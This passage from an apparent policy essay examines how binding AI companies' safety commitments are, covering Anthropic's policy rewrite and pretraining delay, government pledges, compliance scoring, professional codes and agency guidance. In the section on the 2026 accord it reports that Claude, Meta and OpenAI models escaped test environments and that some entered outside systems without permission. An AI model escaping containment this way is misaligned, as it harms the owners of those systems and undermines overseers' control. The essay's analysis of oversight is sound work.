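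The competitor clause only partly supports Karnofsky. The second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards once a rival had passed a threshold or was about to pass it. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to cross the threshold. Anthropic could make that change under its general right to amend the policy, but not under the old exception. The early RSP seems to have imposed a real duty that lasted until the next amendment, while Anthropic let people believe it would last longer. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression, though on balance they prefer the new policy's honesty to a promise the company would not have kept.

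### What can hold a company to its own text

When a company can rewrite its own safety policy, how strongly the policy binds it depends on who else has to agree to a decision and what the company would lose by breaking or abandoning the policy.

Some decisions at Anthropic need approval from above management. If the company goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are as dangerous, the Risk Report must be approved by its board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the directors. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These powers could stop or delay a bad decision if the trustees were willing to use them. The April essay expresses doubt about this, given the trust's composition and Anthropic's past conduct. Williams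 and Freund would have preferred a simpler rule requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability.

Below the board, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and employees can report suspected violations anonymously. In March 2026 Anthropic published a wider reporting policy, which protects staff against retaliation and lets them make informal inquiries about possible violations. Employees with regular clearance also receive the Risk Reports without redactions, so many people could notice if the public version were seriously misleading.

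AI companies compete hard for staff, which gives employees some influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But employees are unlikely to insist on a pause that they think would only help a rival. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field.

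Outside review of Anthropic has grown since version 3.0 of its policy. The policy provides for a third party to check every year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments, but Williams and Freund complained that on substance it would effectively be "grading its own homework". In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly an employee's access.

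Amodei has compared this kind of monitoring to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. He is right that METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release. But its presence makes a breach harder to hide, and every informal penalty depends on someone discovering the breach.

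The company's reputation is the remaining constraint, and the February rewrite tested it. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, so anyone could see that it had removed the promise to pause. Critics accused it of breaking its word, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it had dialled back its safety commitments. Anthropic went ahead anyway, but it made the change before the old policy had forced it to stop, explained its reasons at length and offered more disclosure in return. These steps suggest that it cared about its reputation, which probably influenced how it gave up the promise more than whether it did so.

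Law plays only a small part in binding a company to its own safety policy. Some US states now require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model would act more reliably as intended. He added that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays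 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step, and version 3.1 had left Anthropic free to take one. It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

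In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a sham. The announcement alone is not enough to settle this, but the transfer of so many staff suggests that the pause was more than a gap in the schedule.

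The delay places little obligation on Anthropic after January. Amodei said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Because Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied, restarting in January would be hard to call a breach.

Amodei also announced a waiting period in firmer terms, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Using the model for that research on the tenth day would plainly break the rule, and evaluators inside the company might notice. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities. It also adopted the wait "as an experiment",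 so it could end it without breaking a promise. Amodei describes this and Anthropic's other voluntary actions as steps that "we hope to formalize over time".

The wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation. Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Lifland is more positive. His model suggests the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day estimates assume that Anthropic keeps to the rule throughout the time when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Competitive pressure would be strongest then, and a company would have the most reason to end an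 experiment.

A commitment would be harder to abandon quietly if it had a threshold that outsiders could measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly pretrained model compresses text. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. This if-then commitment would use a number instead of a judgement about danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could respect the limit while its models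 became considerably more capable.

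## Joint pledges to governments and whether companies keep them

AI developers have made three prominent joint pledges to governments: to the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. None of them gave anyone the power to penalise a company that broke it. Joint pledges ought still to be harder to escape than a promise one company makes alone, because rivals and officials also know about them and no signatory can rewrite the text by itself. Anthropic, by contrast, could drop its own promise to pause without asking anyone outside the company.

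### What the companies promised

The Biden White House presented the 2023 commitments as a way to ensure that AI products are safe before release, according to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, with outside help, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Finally, they promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

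The Seoul commitments had a wider group of signatories, with sixteen companies at first and four more later, including firms from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that level.

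On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. All six companies had already signed the pledge at Seoul. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both earlier pledges, did not sign this one.

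| Pledge | Signatories | Main duties | Deadline | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; then Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI; then Apple | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | None; companies were to start at once | Nobody |
| Seoul, 2024 | Twenty companies from several countries | Set risk thresholds, publish a safety framework, hold back models whose risks stay too high | February 2025, for the framework | Nobody, though anyone can see whether a framework exists |
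| White House, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Four layers of controls and audits | None reported | Each company's auditor and board committee |

### The four layers of the 2026 accord

The 2026 accord is narrower than the earlier pledges and deals mostly with how a company supervises itself. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

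1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
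4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on break-ins followed several disclosures by AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed cases in which models got outside their test environments.

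Suppose another model escapes from a test in this way. Under the first layer, a monitoring program should raise an alarm. The internal team should already have made sure that the program was on and that someone reads its alarms. The external auditor should check whether the team's account is true, and the board committee should make sure managers fix the fault even if that delays a release. A mistake would have to get past several groups with different interests, which is an advantage over a single safety team that reports to the managers who want to launch.

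The main weakness is the standard the auditors apply. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording under which they assess whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with a weak control that works as designed. The first layer calls for "robust" controls, but the company decides what is robust.

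Companies also choose their financial auditors, but those auditors apply published accounting standards, and regulators can punish them for careless work. The accord so far has no such standards or penalties, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Mascellino does not report any duty to publish the auditors' findings, so an outsider may learn that a company has hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found. Anthropic's agreement in October to let METR assess its models and practices looks like an early version of the third layer. No one has had time to study how well the six companies are complying.

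### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a way to enforce it.

On the most natural reading, he meant that the signatories had given their word. If a company never hired an auditor, its rivals and the public could fairly accuse it of breaking a promise, and it could not excuse itself by saying that the law had not required one. The leaders also signed in person, which makes it harder for them to blame a subordinate. But a personal promise may lapse when that person leaves the job, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a half-hearted audit counts as keeping it.

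Trump may also have meant that the government would be watching, and a president can put pressure on a company in many ways without suing it. His remarks to reporters, however, were more about people who misuse AI, and did not threaten companies that skip an audit. He expected models to do good, and said that when they did not, "we are going to nab them", naming the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses.

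A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A group that senior could press a company to honour the accord, but it would first need to know what the auditors had found.

Trump also described the accord as "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The comparison has some basis, because constitutions can bind governments even where no court enforces them. But a constitution normally also establishes offices, divides power between them and settles who may amend it, while the accord leaves those matters to each company.

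Attendees disagreed about how much the accord settled. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Amodei both called it "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, as treating it as "mission accomplished". If the signatories expect further steps, doing the minimum would fall short of the spirit of the accord, whereas on Sacks's view there may be nothing more to do.

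### How researchers scored the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators that they had drawn from the text, with two to seven indicators for each of the eight commitments. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for instance, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

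The researchers accepted only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety policies. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. They searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company scored one on an indicator if its documents showed that it had met it, and zero if they did not or if the search found nothing.

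Two of the researchers independently scored every pair, giving a source and a quotation each time, and the whole group then discussed the disagreements. Before that discussion, the two had agreed on 75.6% of the pairs. The paper calls this substantial, but many of the judgements were evidently difficult, since random scoring would have produced agreement on about half.

| Company | Score | Signed | Member of the Frontier Model Forum? |
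|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 | No |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | September 2023 | No |
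| Apple | 13% | July 2024 | No |

(The paper lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

The average score was 53%, with the July 2023 signatories averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the July group scored higher because it had more time, since both groups had over 15 months. They suggest that the commitments were a better fit for its existing business. The July group consisted of Inflection and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. The Forum members averaged 74%, while Inflection scored no better than the weakest of the September group. A single company cannot prove much, but this suggests that the kind of company mattered more than when it signed.

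Membership also raised the scores directly, but only slightly. Seven companies earned a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, usually the Forum.

Results varied even more between commitments. Companies did best on marking and tracing AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. However, half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and they received full marks because the commitment did not apply to them. Four of the 30 indicators covered this subject, so these companies automatically received 13 points out of 100, the same as Apple's total score. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

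Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, which does not match the individual scores. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. The low average for rewards is more surprising, since a company that offers them has good reason to advertise them.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing information, thanks to a consortium run by the US government. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of sharing non-public information with the government they had made the pledge to. They were also the only two whose testing covered every category of risk in the commitments. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand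 AI.

### Disclosure is not conduct

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a zero does not mean that a company broke its promise. This matters most for security, where a company may have good reasons to keep its precautions secret. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each security indicator, so some disclosure is evidently possible without revealing too much. That is a fair criticism of the eleven companies that scored zero on security, but the scores don't measure how well those companies guarded their model weights.

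High scores can also overstate how well a company keeps its pledges. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. A company's documents may also describe procedures that staff follow badly or not at all.

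The method cannot show what the pledge caused either, because it does not compare the signatories with companies that did not sign or with what the signatories would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it. They also propose fitting commitments to each company's business, since some 2023 signatories largely did not develop models and had few weights to protect.

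An earlier check reached similar conclusions from different evidence. A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. It found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information and public reporting, as Wang and colleagues recount. Journalists can ask about unpublished work, but they depend on companies to describe themselves accurately.

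### What has happened since the scoring

The scores describe the end of 2024 and would probably be higher today, at least for the largest developers. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish and follow safety frameworks. The federal review of unreleased models that began in June 2026 gives companies another way to share information with the government. It would therefore be hard to separate the pledge's effects on any new scores from those of later law and policy.

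On the day the 2026 accord was signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to emails described in the report, as summarised by Duball, executives had called for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks.

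OpenAI had the highest score in the study, at 83%. The two findings are compatible, because the study counted only what OpenAI chose to publish. It's not clear that OpenAI broke the 2023 commitments, which called for testing but didn't specify how careful it had to be. Still, the episode is a strong reason not to treat the score as a measure of how safely the company behaves. One of the five points OpenAI missed was for empowering its trust and safety team.

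Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to judge on one point, which is whether a company has published a safety framework. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. Williams and Freund's count after February 2026 was also twelve, which suggests that few of the other eight had published one by then. A company that publishes one now may be doing so because a state law requires it.

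Only 60% of the companies kept a clear promise with a fixed date, made in front of several governments. That is a poor result for a promise that was so easy to keep. But only a handful of companies had a framework of any kind when they made the pledge, so either the promise or the example of the leading companies seems to have had some effect.

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. Anthropic's rewrite is hard to reconcile with that promise, because the company withdrew its own commitment to pause but remains a signatory to the joint one. Anthropic could argue that the Seoul text lets it set its own thresholds and that it has not yet released a model in breach of the promise. No court or regulator can assess that defence, so the joint promise offered little more protection than Anthropic's own commitment.

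### Do pledges lead to law or replace it?

Supporters of voluntary pledges often see them as an early stage of regulation. On this account, companies agree on a rough list of precautions and learn by trying them out, and the better ones become standard industry practice. Legislators can then require those measures at little cost to the leading companies, which may even welcome a law that binds their competitors too. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the 2026 accord as the beginning of a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves other questions open.

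Safety frameworks began with Anthropic's own policy and spread through the Seoul commitments. The EU's code of practice of July 2025 commits its signatories to have one. California made frameworks compulsory for large developers in a law signed that September, and New York followed in December. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an emerging global convergence. Illinois has since joined the two states, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in applying its law to affect AI governance around the world.

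It is less certain that the pledges caused this, because legislators could have copied Anthropic's policy even if the Seoul summit had never taken place. Only some of the promises have become law. AEI describes the three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are mainly duties to plan and disclose, and they do not include the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

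Critics reply that a pledge can take the place of a law, because politicians can use it to show that they have acted and companies can use it to argue that legislation is unnecessary or premature. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make it look as if a company has taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said in response to the 2026 accord that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Duball, who quotes him, calls the accord a stopgap.

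The federal record gives the critics more support. The 2023 signatories intended their promises to last until regulation covered the same issues, and three years later Congress has not passed that regulation. Biden issued an executive order with some binding requirements in October 2023, but the government later rescinded it. The voluntary commitments remained in place, perhaps because they constrained companies so little that nobody needed to repeal them. By September 2026, pressure for new rules was high after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Washington responded with another pledge, which set no date or condition for turning its measures into law.

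To show that the accord displaced a law, however, critics would need a reason to think one was otherwise likely. Trump already opposed federal legislation, Congress was at an impasse, and the Speaker of the House said that technological change had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete. The accord may have resulted from the deadlock rather than caused it. Signing earlier pledges also did not stop company leaders from asking for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation in July 2026. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role.

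China's experience does not fit either account very well, because companies there made their pledges after the law was in place, and the pledges extended to risks that the law had barely covered. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. In December 2024, seventeen companies pledged to assess their models before release, which many of them already had to do, and to keep testing them afterwards. A new version of the pledge in July 2025 added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

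In the United States, states that were not parties to the pledges have passed the new statutes, while the federal government, which obtained two of the three pledges, has left the subject to the companies. The states' freedom to legislate may not last. Members of Congress have already tried to override state AI laws, and Zhang and colleagues note that a presidential order of December 2025 generally cannot do so without Congress. If Congress overrode the state laws and enacted nothing in their place, companies' legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework would become a voluntary promise again, and the critics would have their clearest example of a pledge replacing a law.

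## Professional codes of conduct

A professional code applies to the people who do the work, whereas the 2026 accord is a promise by companies. An engineer could therefore in principle have a duty under a code even if the employer has promised nothing. How binding that duty is depends largely on whether people need permission to practise the profession.

### Licences and memberships

Doctors and lawyers who break their profession's rules can lose their licence to practise. Licensing can also make a private association's code enforceable. Membership of the American Medical Association is voluntary, for example, but Ohio law allows the state medical board to discipline a doctor for violating the association's code of ethics. California's law on safety frameworks contains a similar statutory hook.

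Software engineers rarely need a licence, and membership of their main professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, is optional. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society both approved their joint *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* as the standard for teaching and practising software engineering. The code is strongly worded, setting out what engineers "shall" do, but an association can discipline only its own members.

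The ACM also has a general code of ethics, with a formal procedure for complaints. Under the procedure in place in 2022, the chair of the ACM's ethics committee could decline any complaint. If a case went to the full council, three-quarters of all council members had to vote for a penalty. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM journals. A publishing ban could seriously damage an academic's career, but it would matter much less to an engineer at an AI company. Appeals went to the ACM's president under that procedure, but the ACM has since set up a committee to hear them.

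The bylaws of the IEEE (2022) similarly provide for censure, suspension and expulsion. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a senior member's five-year suspension for violating the IEEE code of ethics. The same notice gave his current affiliation with a university in New York, so the finding had evidently not excluded him from academia.

### How an advisory opinion on AI gains force

The American Bar Association (ABA) cannot license or disbar anyone either. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of generative AI. Muchman (2024), a member of the committee, describes it as guidance. The opinion covers the technology's main risks. For instance, lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spent, even if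 the work would have taken longer without AI.

Opinion 512 interprets the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that has no force until a state adopts its own version. That version then binds every lawyer licensed in the state. Many federal courts also apply state conduct rules to the lawyers who appear before them. No one can discipline a lawyer for disobeying Opinion 512 itself, but a lawyer who ignores its advice may well break a rule that carries penalties.

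*Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, illustrates those penalties. Two California lawyers representing a family seeking asylum filed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases and attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them. The table compares the lawyers' conduct with the binding rules and with the ABA's advice.

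| Binding California rule | Opinion 512's advice on the matching model rule | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understand the tool's limits and check its output | Filed the brief although no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited |
| Claims need a basis in law | Check that the authorities are real and support the argument | Rested arguments on invented cases |
| Honesty towards the court | Correct false statements, including false citations | Blamed typing or copying errors; one lawyer told the judges three times that nobody had used AI |
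| Supervision of staff | Set a clear policy on AI and take reasonable steps to see that staff follow it | Banned AI but left legal research to unlicensed writers without checking it |

The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every pending case. For two years, all lawyers at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether they used AI in a filing. The court also sent the order to the State Bar of California for possible further proceedings. It said an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty.

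The judges relied on a similar guide from a committee of the California bar and did not cite Opinion 512. They quoted the guide's statement that competence "requires more than the mere detection and elimination of false AI-generated results". The binding rule on competence doesn't mention AI, so the guide had some weight in interpreting it. But the guide probably didn't decide the case, because a California appeals court had already held that lawyers must read every authority they cite. The lawyers breached their duties by signing and filing the brief, and the Ninth Circuit added that whether a machine or a person had invented the cases mattered only to the question of honesty.

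The court called the firm's own ban on AI irrelevant, because the lawyers had no plausible innocent explanation for the errors and no basis for ruling out AI.

One court's finding can also affect a lawyer's right to practise elsewhere. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended one of the two lawyers from the immigration courts for the same six months. Federal regulations required it to suspend him immediately once it received a certified copy of the Ninth Circuit's order. He argued that a duty to disclose or verify his use of AI would be enough, but the board disagreed. His firm mainly handles immigration cases, so the two suspensions kept him from much of his usual work.

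Suspension can work even when a fine does not, because the court does not have to collect anything from the lawyer. On 24 November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for misconduct in other matters, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). When a federal judge asked her for copies of the four cases, she submitted 1,395 pages that did not include them. The judge imposed a $7,500 penalty in October 2025, and she had paid none of it by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

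### Whether the ACM code changes decisions

A code without serious penalties might still influence people by reminding them what good practice is. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), adapting an earlier experiment on business students. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture, while the rest read that the ACM code was its backbone and saw a short version of the code, with access to the full text.

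The participants then answered 11 vignettes, each describing a dilemma and offering two possible actions and an "unsure" option. The researchers based most of the vignettes on questions that programmers had posted online, on topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. In one, a developer could either stay late at the office or download company data onto a personal drive to work at home. Among the professionals, 5 of the 49 who had seen the code chose the download, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not.

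None of the 11 vignettes showed a statistically significant difference among either students or professionals. Some students might have skipped the code, so the researchers repeated the analysis without those who had neither opened the full text nor spent 30 seconds on the background page. They still found no significant difference.

This experiment is fairly good evidence that a brief look at the code has no large effect, but it could have a smaller one. With about 50 professionals in each group, a test on a single vignette would usually fail to detect the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. The control group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder rather than with no reminder. The researchers measured what people said they would do, and a real developer would often have more than two options. McNamara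 and colleagues note that several experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

Knowledge of a real scandal seemed to matter more. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen affair, in which software made diesel cars look cleaner during emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards said they would write software to evade a test, and the other students were significantly more willing to do so. However, the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about Volkswagen, so the students who recognised the case may already have cared more about ethics.

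Nobody in the experiment risked a penalty either, so the results are weak evidence of how developers would treat a code if they could lose a licence for breaking it.

### Codes as evidence in malpractice cases

The court in *Lnu* disciplined the asylum seekers' lawyers over false citations even though their clients won the case. A malpractice claim, by contrast, requires the client to prove that they suffered a loss because the lawyer fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent lawyer would have done.

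Under the ABA's Model Rules, breaking a conduct rule does not in itself give a client the right to sue, but it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard of conduct. Malpractice damages can be much larger than a disciplinary fine. In a case unrelated to AI, two former clients of the suspended Cleveland lawyer won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a dispute with a roofing company.

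An injured person would find it much harder to use a code in this way against an AI engineer. American courts have mostly refused to recognise malpractice by computer specialists. A federal court in New Jersey rejected a claim of "computer malpractice" as early as 1979. An ordinary negligence claim is still possible, but the engineer usually has no client who hired them personally and relied on their judgement. It would also be difficult to prove that one engineer's mistake caused the harm, because many people contribute to a large model. The injured person would normally sue the company instead.

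The codes are also weak evidence of what a competent engineer does. The victim's lawyer could point out that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society call their joint code the standard for practising software engineering, but the defence could answer that many engineers have never heard of such codes. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the McNamara experiment were familiar with the ACM and knew it had a code of ethics.

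The ACM's code tells members to avoid harm, but that instruction doesn't specify how thoroughly they should test a model before release. Lawyers' duty of competence is just as vague, but courts have published many decisions on what it requires. The Ninth Circuit explained its reasoning at length so that other lawyers would take it as a warning, and the Board of Immigration Appeals designated its own decision as a precedent. The ACM, by contrast, keeps its proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, so outsiders learn little from its cases about what the code means in practice. An article in Communications of the ACM discusses a draft policy for disclosing more about violations, and notes that the policy would go beyond the usual practice of professional societies.

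### Should AI engineers need a licence?

The best argument for licensing is that it would give engineers a reason to refuse an employer's orders, and some protection when they did. McNamara and colleagues recount that Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers about the test-evading software but did not go to the authorities. A licensed engineer could have answered that complying would end their career, and Volkswagen could not have solved the problem by hiring another licensed engineer, who would have faced the same risk. A licensing body could also publish its decisions, which would gradually make a vague code more precise.

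A licence could also make one person clearly responsible. The law might require a licensed engineer to sign the safety assessment of a new model, much as a lawyer signs a brief. The engineer would then have to answer for the assessment, even if colleagues or AI tools had helped prepare it.

The main objection to licensing is that nobody yet knows what to put in the exam, and a syllabus could be out of date before the first candidates qualified. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, partly because it thought the idea premature. American licensing boards later offered an exam in software engineering, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it in six years. This shows that engineers saw little value in an optional licence, but it is weak evidence about a compulsory one.

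Compulsory licensing would keep some capable people out of the field, and a broad definition of "AI engineer" could cover anyone who builds a product on top of someone else's model. Executives usually decide when to release a model, so a licence might shift the blame to employees who cannot stop them. Licensing also doesn't prevent all misconduct, since the lawyers who filed invented cases were licensed.

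A narrower scheme seems more promising. It would require a licence only for the people who sign safety assessments for the most capable models, which would exempt most engineers and put the duty close to the decision that matters. But a disciplinary body would still need a standard for deciding whether an engineer had been wrong to sign. The auditors under the 2026 accord also lack such a standard, and licensing engineers would not in itself provide one.

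## What agency guidance binds in US law

A public agency could write the standard that auditors and disciplinary bodies lack. In the United States, how binding that standard would be depends largely on how the agency adopted it. An agency that wants to bind the public generally has to publish a proposal and consider objections first. Without those steps, the result is guidance, which may explain a duty but cannot create one. Agencies sometimes try to create duties through guidance anyway, so courts have developed tests to identify when they do.

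### Legislative rules, interpretive rules and policy statements

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the procedure for most federal agencies. Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* explains that an agency making a rule must publish a notice, take public comments, and issue a concise statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. Lawyers call this notice and comment. A rule that an agency makes this way, using power Congress has given it, is a legislative rule. It binds the public much as a statute does, and also binds the agency until the agency changes it by the same procedure.

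Most guidance documents are either interpretive rules or general statements of policy, both of which the APA exempts from notice and comment. In an interpretive rule, the agency states what it thinks an existing statute or regulation means. In a policy statement, the agency tells the public how it plans to use its discretion, for example which violations it will pursue first.

The difference matters most when the agency brings a case. The invented agency described earlier enforces a law on reasonable security and wants developers to test new models for hacking ability. If a legislative rule required the test, the agency would only have to prove that the developer released a model without one. If the agency had instead announced that it reads the law as calling for a test, it would have to prove that skipping the test was unreasonable, and the developer could reply that another precaution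 worked just as well. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. FPC* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, said that an agency applying a policy statement must be ready to defend the policy as if it had never issued the statement.

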